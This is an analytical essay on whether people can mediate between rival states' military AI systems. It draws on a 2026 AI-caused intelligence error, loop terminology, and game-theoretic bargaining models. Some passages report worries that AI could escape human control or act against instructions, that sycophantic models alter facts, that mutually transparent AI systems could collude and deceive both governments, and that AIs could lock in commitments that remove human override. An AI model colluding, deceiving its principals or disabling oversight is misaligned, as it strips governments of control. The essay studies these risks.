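# Human intermediaries between rival AI systems in catastrophic conflict

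## AI systems in conflict and the roles people can hold between them

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, pick targets and, in a few weapons, attack without a further order. When two hostile sides both do this, a conflict can arise from their systems' reports and recommendations as well as from their leaders' aims. A human intermediary is a person or body that passes information, proposals or guarantees between such sides. Diplomats and neutral states have long done this work between human adversaries. It is much less clear whether people can still do it when AI systems supply the facts or take the actions, and this matters most where a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

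A near miss in 2026 shows what such a crisis could look like. During the US war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship and stood down only after officials realised that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Military planes were already in the air by the time the forces stood down, and CNN's account does not explain how officials caught the error, as Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI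 warfare's risks*.

Only the American use of AI is on record, so the Chinese side of this example is hypothetical. Suppose a Chinese naval headquarters runs its own advisory system. The system calculates from the approaching aircraft that an attack on Chinese shipping has probably begun, and it recommends that an escort vessel point its fire-control radar at the aircraft. The American system receives the radar signal and raises its estimate that the ship carries something worth defending. Each recommendation is reasonable given its inputs, but each becomes evidence for the other side, and nobody in either headquarters can see that the dispute rests on a mislabelled crate.

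### Three kinds of AI system

In the real incident, people made every decision, and the chatbot served only as a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information and recommends actions to a person who formally decides. Rival governments are adopting this kind of system. The US military runs Maven, a command-and-control system from the company Palantir, and Keating reports that it enabled a barrage against 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Chinese procurement records show the army seeking servers able to run the language models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to a US congressional report summarised in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

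An AI agent goes further by carrying out multi-step tasks on its own, within the authority its principal (the person or government it acts for) has given it. Some weapons have a narrow version of this authority. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, and Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, gives both examples. It also describes a wider ambition that the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which systems would plan, test and carry out chains of actions alongside a commander. That is a vendor's description, and the article warns that contractors use whatever terms win contracts.

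Military planners in the United States and China are nonetheless moving toward greater automation. Vincent (2026) reported on December 2, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the Pentagon is setting deadlines for the new command. In China, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads an army engineering university, has proposed using AI to automate decisions in real time, according to Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian-language report, *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars*. No government has announced that it lets an AI agent bargain with an enemy or start hostilities.

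Then there are AI systems that pursue goals no principal gave them or can reliably withdraw. People in the industry take this prospect seriously. The Straits Times mentions one researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears that the technology could escape human control, and a second employee who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent. These are forecasts; present models sometimes act against their instructions, but none is known to command forces or hold territory as a party to a war.

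An intermediary's job differs across these cases because the parties they can negotiate with differ, though people group them together because they all fit under "AI conflict". If AI systems only advise two governments, the governments can still talk to each other, even if the advice is bad. If AI agents act for a government, an intermediary may persuade the government, but its agent may act before the new instruction arrives. If an AI system follows its own goals, there may be no government to negotiate with.

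### Five roles

The principal has the broadest power in a crisis. In the ship case, the principals are the US president and China's leadership, and either could end the crisis by changing their forces' objectives. But they learn about the cargo from subordinates, who learned about it from software.

A supervisor is a person who must approve, or can stop, what one side's AI system does. The officials who halted the interception acted as supervisors, though they were checking a machine's claim and the machine controlled no weapon.

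Two systems can also contradict each other. If the American one reports that a crate holds weapons components and the Chinese one reports industrial pumps, someone has to judge which claim to believe. This is harder than tallying the systems' answers, because even agreement between them might mean little. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train systems for defence. If one side's software learned from the other's, both could make the same mistake about the crate.

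A message-carrier passes statements between the sides without changing them. A mediator also helps shape an agreement but cannot impose one. The sides might agree, for example, that the aircraft will turn back and inspectors from a third country will open the crate at the next port. Once the aircraft have gone, however, the ship can sail on, so the deal may need a guarantor, who vouches for it and responds to any breach, for instance by holding the cargo or making the breach public.

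One person can fill several of these roles, but the roles can conflict. If a judge rules that the American system was wrong, Washington may be less willing to use the same person as a mediator an hour later. Fewer of the roles also apply as the AI gains independence. All five have a clear meaning while software only advises. If a system pursues its own goals, it has no principal and its supervisor has, by assumption, already lost control, so the judge, the mediator and the guarantor have to deal with the system directly.

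### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion concerns only the supervisor and describes their position relative to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part once the system is running. Just Security roughly matches the first position to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and the second to "operator-supervised" weapons. The Pentagon's remaining category, the fully autonomous weapon, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

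The person's position often depends more on policy than on engineering. The weapons company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can fly a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a person in the loop. A change of orders could remove that person from the loop without changing the hardware, and an enemy watching the drone approach would see no difference.

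In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to give up the "loop" vocabulary. DiNapoli argues that a person's position depends on where the analyst draws the loop. In DiNapoli's example, a driver who sets adaptive cruise control and steers is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of the narrower process that manages speed and distance. DiNapoli's other complaint, that the label sets no minimum for how much the human has to contribute, seems more serious. Soldiers in the early Gaza war were in the loop, but Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that they often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10 per cent of the time. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly objects that the language falsely implies continuous human oversight.

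More human control isn't always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points to the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example works well for aircraft but applies less well to a crisis between states, where an opponent is reacting and no computer has a known best response to follow.

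The loop terms are worth keeping because they mark whether a system waits for a person, but they don't describe roles between the two sides. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert his superiors when a computer warned of an American missile launch, and he was right that the warning was false. He was a supervisor, and his restraint was enough because the Americans had launched nothing and the only problem was an error on the Soviet side. A supervisor like Petrov in the invented Chinese headquarters could keep the escort's radar switched off, but he couldn't tell the Americans what is in the crate in a way they would believe, or know whether their aircraft would turn back. He would answer to one government and see only that government's data. A supervisor on the American side would be in the same position. In a 2024 statement, the US and China kept nuclear launch authority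 away from AI, but that statement concerns supervisors like these within each country, not anyone between the two.

### What an intermediary needs

An effective intermediary needs enough time, enough understanding of what the AI systems are doing, trust from both sides, and leverage to change what the systems do. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful human involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output. This definition covers the understanding and leverage that a supervisor needs on one side of a conflict. An intermediary also needs both sides' trust and has to understand the systems on both sides.

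Time is the condition critics of military AI raise most readily. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

People can fail to understand a situation even when they have plenty of time. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists fabricated outputs, misclassifications and opaque decision processes among the weaknesses of battlefield AI, and says stress and short deadlines make matters worse. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that China's military newspaper has raised a related worry about models that alter facts to match a user's biases. People also tend to follow a machine's advice despite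 conflicting evidence, which is called automation bias. Annett and Giordano observe that a system that ranks the options has narrowed the choice before any person looks at it. A mediator who speaks only to commanders may therefore be hearing the system's framing secondhand, from people who don't recognize it as framing.

Each side has trouble trusting the other because assurances about one's own AI are easy to give. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the official newspaper of the body that commands China's armed forces. The newspaper ran 45 articles in 2018 insisting that a human commander has the last word when AI is in use, and 153 in 2025. Lim reads the count as evidence of an institutional commitment but does not claim that officers believe it, and a keyword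 search could not show what happens in a command post. Investigations and removals have also left only one of the six men Xi Jinping appointed to that body in 2022, so there are fewer experienced commanders to exercise the promised judgment. An American planner has little reason to rely on the newspaper. If both governments let an outsider check who really decides, that person could provide assurance that neither government can provide for itself.

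Leverage may be direct, such as the power to pause a system, or indirect, through a principal who has that power. The person with leverage is often not someone both sides will listen to. The supervisor can stop one side's system but has no standing with the other side, while a neutral diplomat may be heard by both governments but have no access to either side's software. How much of each condition a person needs also depends on the role. A guarantor needs more technical understanding than a message-carrier, because vouching for an AI system's future conduct requires some grounds for predicting it.

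### The decision window

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to quantify. The decision window runs from the first sign of an event to the last moment when a response can still change the outcome. Within that window, a person or system must detect the event, report it, interpret it, decide on a response and transmit the order. The intermediary must work within the time left for deciding.

The best-documented example, which involves no AI, is how the US would respond to an incoming Russian missile. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lays out this response minute by minute. The timeline below groups it into the five steps.

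| Step | Minutes after launch | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0 to 1 | A satellite picks up the missile's hot plume | 1 |
| Report | 1 to 4 | Early-warning teams state how confident they are in the threat | 3 |
| Interpret | 4 to 10 | The president and advisers join a call, and a commander explains the threat and the options | 6 |
| Decide | 10 to 17 | The president deliberates while ground radars confirm the attack | 7 |
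| Transmit | 17 to 22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and crews authenticate it | 5 |

American land-based missiles then leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads land. The other four steps take 15 of the first 22 minutes, leaving seven for the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates two to three minutes at best, and adds that nobody can countermand the order once it has gone out.

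An intermediary would have to work within those seven minutes. If a message to Moscow and its answer take three minutes together, which is optimistic given the need for translation, Blair's figure leaves time for two exchanges and a minute to think. NTI's figure leaves time for one exchange at most, and none to act on the reply.

AI could lengthen this interval as well as shorten it. If better software cut the time for interpreting from six minutes to two, the time for deciding would grow from seven minutes to eleven. Partly for this reason, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon, recommends better tools for presenting information. The gain lasts only if governments leave the saved minutes to people and the other side's weapons don't speed up to match.

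The deadline is partly a choice. Minute 22 matters because missiles in silos are vulnerable, but in Blair's timeline American submarines launch from minute 35 onwards, after the first warheads have exploded, so a president who waited could still retaliate. Chambers and colleagues agree that forces able to survive an attack reduce the pressure to decide early, though they advise keeping the option of a prompt launch because they think it deters attack. They define a constrained window by what a government stands to lose as time passes, and they separate windows of minutes from windows of hours or a few days. The Chinese ship probably belonged with the longer ones, because cargo ships are slow. Unless this one was about to reach port, the Americans would have lost little by taking another day to find out what was on board.

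## What game theory says an intermediary can do

Even with plenty of time, an intermediary has to change what at least one side decides to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives exact conditions for when that is possible. The models below treat each side as a single actor who calculates correctly. They describe a real crisis poorly because they leave out panic, pride and confusion, but they are still a useful check. If an intermediary can't help two sides that calculate perfectly, any help it gives real ones must come from something the models leave out, such as calming people down or catching their mistakes.

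### Why a costly war needs explaining

Most of this work builds on a puzzle that Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose lives and money in a war, whoever wins, so both would do better to agree in advance on whatever the war would eventually settle. A government's hope of gaining from a war can't explain the war by itself, because a bargain could have delivered the same gain without the fighting.

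Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. Each side's expected result from fighting is its chance of winning times 100, minus its costs, and it should accept any share larger than that. The deals that satisfy both sides form the bargaining range, whose width equals their combined costs. In Fearon's illustration, the odds are even and fighting costs each side 20. Each side then expects 30 from war, so any split that gives both more than 30 is better than fighting.

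The argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize. The third assumption looks doubtful for things like thrones and holy places. Fearon replies that governments can usually add money or other issues to even out a deal, but concedes that they often don't. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a quarrel over which prince would rule Spain, and the two sides presumably treated the throne as indivisible.

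Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why the sides miss a better deal when one exists. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it, since it gets better terms by seeming tougher than it is. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides today but one of them would have a reason to break it later.

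Ignorance alone doesn't explain war, because the sides could ask each other what they would fight over. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. German leaders knew that Russia would give such warnings whether or not it meant to fight.

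### A worked example

Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and that each side loses 10 if they fight, whoever wins. A is either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. The two are equally likely, and only A knows which is true. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

A strong A expects 70 from war (80 minus 10) and a weak A expects 30. If A accepts an offer equal to what it expects from war, B has two offers worth considering, 30 and 70.

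| B's offer to A | If A is strong | If A is weak | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Peace, B keeps 30 | Peace, B keeps 30 | 30 |
| 30 | War, B expects 10 | Peace, B keeps 70 | 40 |

B knows the odds and does better on average with the low offer, so it offers 30, and war breaks out half the time even though B has made no error.

Suppose a messenger now brings B a statement from A about A's strength. A weak A gets 30 if it admits its weakness and 70 if it claims to be strong and B believes it. Both weak and strong A will therefore claim to be strong. B learns nothing from the claim and still offers 30, so the chance of war stays at one half. The messenger's honesty makes no difference, because the lie comes from A.

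An intermediary who can verify A's strength prevents war entirely. B offers 70 if the intermediary finds that A is strong and 30 if it finds that A is weak, and A accepts in either case. B's average payoff rises from 40 to 50. The extra 10 is the average loss that the two sides now avoid, since a war destroys 20 in total and used to happen half the time.

A gains nothing from this, since it still receives 70 if strong and 30 if weak, so it has no particular reason to let an inspector in. B could give A a reason by sharing its gain. If B offers 72 to an A that proves its strength, a strong A gets more than before and B still averages 49. The inspector only needs to be able to confirm strength, because B can safely treat an A that refuses inspection as weak.

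A harder obstacle is that some strengths disappear once the enemy learns of them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Fearon attributes Japan's better estimate to superior intelligence, which also helped it plan an effective offensive. To correct Russia's estimate, Japan would have had to reveal some of what it planned to use against Russia. A verifier in such a case needs permission to see the secret and a reputation for passing on only the conclusion.

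If the cost of fighting to each side rises from 10 to anything above 20, B switches to the generous offer and there is no war, even without an intermediary. (The generous offer leaves B with 20 plus the cost of the war it avoids, while the low offer still averages 40.) Sides that correctly foresee ruin don't risk it for a modest prize, but they may still take a smaller step whose risk seems acceptable, such as boarding a ship or mobilising troops. Fearon points out that governments sometimes run a real risk of war on purpose, because a bluffer could just as easily make a threat that carries no risk. An intermediary who can establish the facts before those smaller steps is therefore more useful than one who arrives when both sides already face the worst outcome.

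### When the intermediary knows only what the parties tell it

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved that in a broad class of bargaining games, a mediator who relies on the parties for information can only bring about outcomes that the parties could have reached by talking directly. This holds whether the mediator is neutral, partisan or in favor of war, and even if it can hold any finite number of meetings, in public or in private, and choose what to pass on.

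The proof assumes that each side's secrets concern its own costs of fighting or how much it values the prize. It also assumes that the mediator has no information of its own, can't check what it hears, can't reward or punish anyone, and can't change the rules of the bargaining. Finally, it assumes that either side can always reject a settlement and fight.

Under these conditions the mediator faces a dilemma. If B will believe what the mediator passes on, A has the same reason to deceive the mediator as it had to deceive B. If B won't believe it, A can safely be frank, but this won't change what B believes. In 1914, for example, the German chancellor deceived Britain, a would-be mediator, by pretending to go along with its proposals for a conference to settle the Serbian dispute. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a sterner warning to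 Germany until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

A go-between can still be useful. Fey and Ramsay compare mediation with direct talks, but when enemies have no way to talk directly, a go-between can achieve whatever direct talks would have. The theorem also covers only disputes in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Two naval patrols that both want to avoid a collision have no reason to lie about which way they will turn, so even a go-between who only passes messages helps them.

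For the disputes that the theorem does cover, the mediator needs its own source of information. Fey and Ramsay mention satellite images and intercepted communications, and give the example of Robert Gates, the American envoy who in 1990 took the results of US intelligence and war games to India and Pakistan to show both countries that a war would hurt them. Records of past disputes give the argument some support, since mediators with independent access to information seem to have done better. But if the secret driving the crisis is how much pain a leader will accept, outside evidence may only hint at the answer, because nobody can inspect a leader's resolve as they could a missile.

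### Why a peace-loving neutral may not be believed

Even an intermediary with its own sources has to convince the listener that it is reporting honestly. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) shows that a neutral party that only wants peace can be the least credible intermediary.

The problem appears as soon as the intermediary's evidence is fallible. In the worked example, suppose that the evidence about A's strength is right 80 per cent of the time. If B trusts the reports, it offers 70 when it hears "strong" and 30 when it hears "weak". War then happens only when A is strong and the evidence says otherwise, which is one time in ten. That is a large improvement on one time in two, and B's average rises to 44. (If the evidence were right less than two-thirds of the time, B would do best to ignore it.)

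A neutral intermediary might have evidence that A is weak. If it says so, B will make the low offer, and there is a one-in-five chance that A is actually strong and will fight. If it says "strong" instead, B will offer 70 and peace is certain. An intermediary that cares only about peace will therefore say "strong" whatever its evidence shows. B can work this out, so it ignores the report and makes the low offer, and the chance of war goes back to one half.

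A slight bias toward B solves this problem. Suppose the intermediary loses 10 points if war breaks out but gains a tenth of a point for every point of the prize that B keeps. When its evidence points to weakness, an honest report is worth 4 points to it on average, and a false alarm is worth 3. When the evidence points to strength, an honest report is worth 3 and a lie loses it 5. It therefore does better by telling the truth in both cases, so B can rely on it. In Kydd's model, the hidden information is the cost of fighting rather than military strength, but the temptation is the same. The model also limits how much bias is useful, because an intermediary too devoted to B's cause will urge B to stand firm even when B, given the same evidence, would rather concede.

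The intermediary's bias has to favour the side being asked to concede. No one can favour both sides on the same issue, so a crisis in which both sides hold secrets might call for two envoys, each close to the government they advise.

Kydd uses two cases to illustrate the point. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri dismissed it. Haig later admitted that he had sympathised with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević, whom Russia had supported, accepted NATO's terms. The second case is less clear because NATO had been bombing Serbia for months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which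 Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the invasion threat mattered little.

The result also suggests why good intermediaries are scarce. A useful intermediary favours B but knows a lot about A, and people usually learn about a government by spending time close to it. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge British resolve well, but it also gave the Argentines a reason not to listen to him.

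An unbiased intermediary may also be honest if it expects a penalty for deception. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that democratic mediators face a higher penalty because their news media are more likely to expose deception. In the example, a neutral intermediary that loses 10 from a war gives up only 2 on average by being honest about a weak A, so any expected penalty above 2 would keep it truthful. This works only if somebody later finds out what the intermediary knew at the time, and if the intermediary cares about its reputation during the crisis.

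### How keeping a secret can help

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that an intermediary can help by withholding information as well as by revealing it, even when it has no sources of its own. In the paper's model, both sides have secrets about their strength. The mediator meets each side privately, hears its report and then proposes how to split what they are disputing. If either side refuses, they fight.

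The following numbers fit their formulas. The prize is 100 and war destroys 20 of it. Sides of equal strength expect 40 each from a war, while a strong side facing a weak one expects 60 and the weak side expects 20. Each side has a 40 per cent chance of being strong. Proposing an equal split to everyone fails because a strong side would get 50 from the split but expects 52 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength. The best mediator follows this rule instead.

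| Private reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 for the strong side three times in four, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 three times in eight, and otherwise quits, so that war follows |

The important case is a strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal. Under this rule, its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, and it can't tell which. War would bring it 60 against a weak opponent and 40 against a strong one, an average of 50, so it has no reason to refuse. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight.

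A weak side also has no reason to bluff, because it gets 47 on average whether it reports honestly or claims to be strong. Claiming to be strong would win it a larger share from a weak opponent but would sometimes lead to war with a strong one. When both sides report honestly, war happens only if both are strong and the mediator quits, which is 10 per cent of the time.

If the sides instead told each other how strong they were, a strong side would always find out when its opponent was weak and would always insist on 60. That would make bluffing more attractive, and the only way to discourage it would be for two sides that both claimed to be strong to fight more often. Even in the best version of these talks in which both sides are honest, the chance of war is about 13 per cent. Hörner and colleagues prove the intermediary's advantage only over simple forms of direct talk, and leave open whether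 much longer conversations could do as well.

Their more surprising result is that the mediator does exactly as well as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. With these numbers, the arbitrator would give a strong side 57.5 against a weak one, which the strong side would reject if it knew its opponent was weak. The mediator reaches the same average by sometimes proposing 60 and sometimes 50, and the strong side accepts both. The chance of war is 10 per cent either way.

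The two papers agree on why this result differs from the theorem that mediators without independent information add nothing. The two models involve different secrets. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the secret is each side's own cost of fighting. Learning that war would be costly for the enemy doesn't change what a side would itself gain by fighting, so hiding this doesn't make that side more willing to accept a given deal. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, the secret is each side's strength. Learning that the enemy is weak makes war more attractive, so hiding it can help. An intermediary therefore has to know which kind of secret is involved before it can tell whether discretion will help.

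Who controls the proposal matters too. In the earlier example, the secret was also A's strength, but no amount of blurring would help because B then writes its own offer. B would offer 70 only if it thought A was at least two-thirds likely to be strong, and a weak A would tell the mediator whatever made B think so. If the mediator's proposal were the only alternative to war, the mediator could suggest 70 for A every time. B would accept the remaining 30 because it expects exactly 30 from an all-out war with an A of unknown strength. But B averages 40 by making its own offers, so it would need a reason to let the mediator take over.

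The weakest part of the scheme is the mediator's promise to quit. Kydd had objected to earlier models of this type because their mediators must let some wars happen after learning enough to prevent them, which nobody would expect of a person who wants peace. The objection applies to the example too. If both sides claim to be strong, a mediator who won't walk out will propose 50–50 every time. A weak side could then expect 54.5 from bluffing instead of 47, so every weak side would bluff and the private reports would become worthless. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who can't commit to walking out may do no better than direct talks, though they cite evidence that real mediators and disputants see the value of such a commitment. The benefits of confidentiality are least secure in the most destructive wars, because a promise to quit is harder to believe from a mediator who expects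 a nuclear exchange if the talks fail than from one in a border dispute, who can leave and come back next month.

Private meetings can also help when the parties don't yet know what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between the sides, proposing terms and helping each side gradually work out that value. This procedure always allows the sides to reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee. It takes time because it depends on repeated visits.

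### Promises that nobody can enforce

Information can't solve a commitment problem, because one can arise even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the prize now yields 100 a year for three years, and the winner of a war takes all the remaining years. Fighting still costs each side 10. Both sides know that A would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on.

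If they fight now, B expects 170 (60 per cent of 300, minus 10) and A expects 110. Both would do better under a deal that gives B 60 every year, which would leave B with 180 and A with 120. But next year A will be strong, and B will then expect only 30 from a war over the last two years. A can then hold B to that 30 and keep 170 for itself, instead of the 80 it had promised to accept. B can foresee this, and even if A hands over the whole prize in the first year, B ends up with only 130, so it attacks now. Fearon argues that preventive war is rational because the rising side cannot bind itself to a deal, not because of the shift in power as such.

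Even if a mediator confirmed every number in that calculation, the war would still happen. A guarantor could prevent it if it could make A lose more than the 90 that A gains by breaking its word. The finding that a mediator can match an arbitrator doesn't help here, because it concerns only private information. The model of Hörner and colleagues ends when the sides accept a split, so neither side has a chance to break the deal later. A guarantor also has a commitment problem. It has to be willing to punish A next year, when A will be stronger and harder to punish, and B has to believe today that it will.

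An intermediary without such power can sometimes still help by giving early warning. If A's future strength depends on a weapons programme that inspectors can watch, A can agree to freeze it, and B can enforce the agreement by threatening to fight while A is still weak. The inspectors don't have to punish A themselves, as long as they detect a breach before it changes the balance of power and B trusts their reports.

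Warning of a breach helps much less when the breach is itself the attack. Suppose two sides are disputing something worth 100, whichever strikes first wins 70 per cent of the time, and each loses 10 by fighting. Each can then expect 60 from striking first, and no division of the 100 gives 60 to both. Each side therefore has a reason to attack first, even if both know everything about each other and trust the intermediary completely. A proposal can remove that reason only if it changes the forces themselves. Weapons that can survive a first attack, like the American submarines in the launch timeline above, reduce what either side gains by striking first. An intermediary may be able to persuade both sides to rely on such weapons, but this has to happen well before the crisis.

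## Direct bargaining between AI systems and the part left to people

In the preventive war example, B attacked because A could not commit to keeping its promise once it grew stronger. An AI system might be able to make such a commitment. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) expects bargaining to change because advanced AI systems may be able to make more credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model each other's behaviour.

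A president can promise to keep a treaty but has little control over whether the next president will. An AI agent could in principle show its opponent the instructions that will govern it next year, or build a successor that can act only within the treaty. It could also run many copies of itself under the same instructions and trade offers in seconds. If A could bind itself in this way, B could safely accept 60 a year, and neither side would need a guarantor. People would still have to decide what the systems may commit to and check whether the commitments are real.

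### Promises written as programs

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if the other side has made a suitable promise of its own. Suppose two rivals, A and B, must decide at the same time whether to dismantle their cyberweapons. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives these payoffs for a game of this kind, with A's listed first.

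| | B disarms | B stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A stays armed | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A and B each get one point more by staying armed, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay armed and get 2 points each, although they would each get 3 if both disarmed.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, modified the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. One such program disarms if the two texts are identical and otherwise stays armed. If both players submit it, both disarm and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and stays armed, so A gets at most 2. The pair is a program equilibrium because neither player can do better by replacing only its own program. Tennenholtz remarks that one may view the computer as a mediator, and no human intermediary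 is needed.

This version breaks easily, because a single extra space in one text would make both programs stay armed. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) looks for sturdier alternatives. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if they are allowed to search through long enough proofs, even though each has to prove something that depends on the other's proof.

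A harder problem is that the program one side discloses may not be the one that controls its actions. Clifton gives the example of two robots that act by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but the code doesn't guarantee which button the arm will press. Likewise, a government could let inspectors read one program while another controlled its drones. Somebody has to check that the disclosed program controls the weapons, and a human inspector whom both sides trust could do this.

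Modern AI systems are also much harder to understand by inspection than short programs, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. A rival may only be able to question a system, or may know only which family of models it comes from. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. They also warn that governments and companies may want AI systems to check one another, and that the same openness could help the systems collude. An outsider who helps two rival systems understand each other might help them make peace or deceive both governments.

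AI systems can already play simple versions of these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. Those games were small and had known payoffs, so the results don't show whether anyone could read a military system's intentions from its code.

### When both sides commit too early

Strong commitments can also cause the war they were meant to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Checking the other side's commitment takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

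Suppose the check takes 30 seconds and each successor will fight rather than take less than 60 per cent. A locks in its demand at second 0 and B at second 10, so B learns of A's commitment at second 30 and A learns of B's at second 40. A mediator who joins at second 41 can propose an equal split, and both governments may want it badly, but the successors now make the decision and their instructions rule it out. Better information doesn't help, because neither successor is mistaken. The mediator would need a way to stop or replace them.

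A government could keep that power, but this would weaken its bargaining position. If B knows that A's president can recall the successor, B has a reason to hold out and put pressure on the president. Likewise, each AI could demand 60 per cent unless the other has made a clashing demand, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each might fear the other would exploit such a retreat by demanding more. Competition therefore gives both sides a reason to remove the human override that would be most useful in an emergency.

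Clifton compares this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both drivers have a reason to do it as early as possible. Closer monitoring can reveal that a rival is building a device to commit itself, but it also makes the device more useful, because throwing out the wheel achieves nothing if the other driver can't see it.

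*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each AI may commit itself to limits on how it will bargain, gather information about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways. This phase ends when each side knows exactly which program the other will use. In the second, the programs announce their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, then either agree or lock in incompatible demands. One program in the model, for example, demands everything if it can prove that the opponent would give in, and otherwise fights for at least half.

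Most of the chances to help come in the first phase. In the model, each AI could learn of the other's commitments through a third-party server that both trust. Such a server could prevent the clash at second 40 by showing each side the other's planned commitment before either took effect. But an AI may deliberately close its channel to show the other side that announcing a harsh demand won't influence it. Both sides might do this at once, and a messenger then couldn't reach either of them.

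The model leaves out private information and treats all commitments as fully credible. Those are large omissions here, since intermediaries in the bargaining models of war were valuable mainly because the two sides had private information about their strength. The model also leaves out the choices of the people who develop the AIs. The author still expects the most promising remedies to stay the same when theorists add private information and weaker commitments, but hasn't yet shown this.

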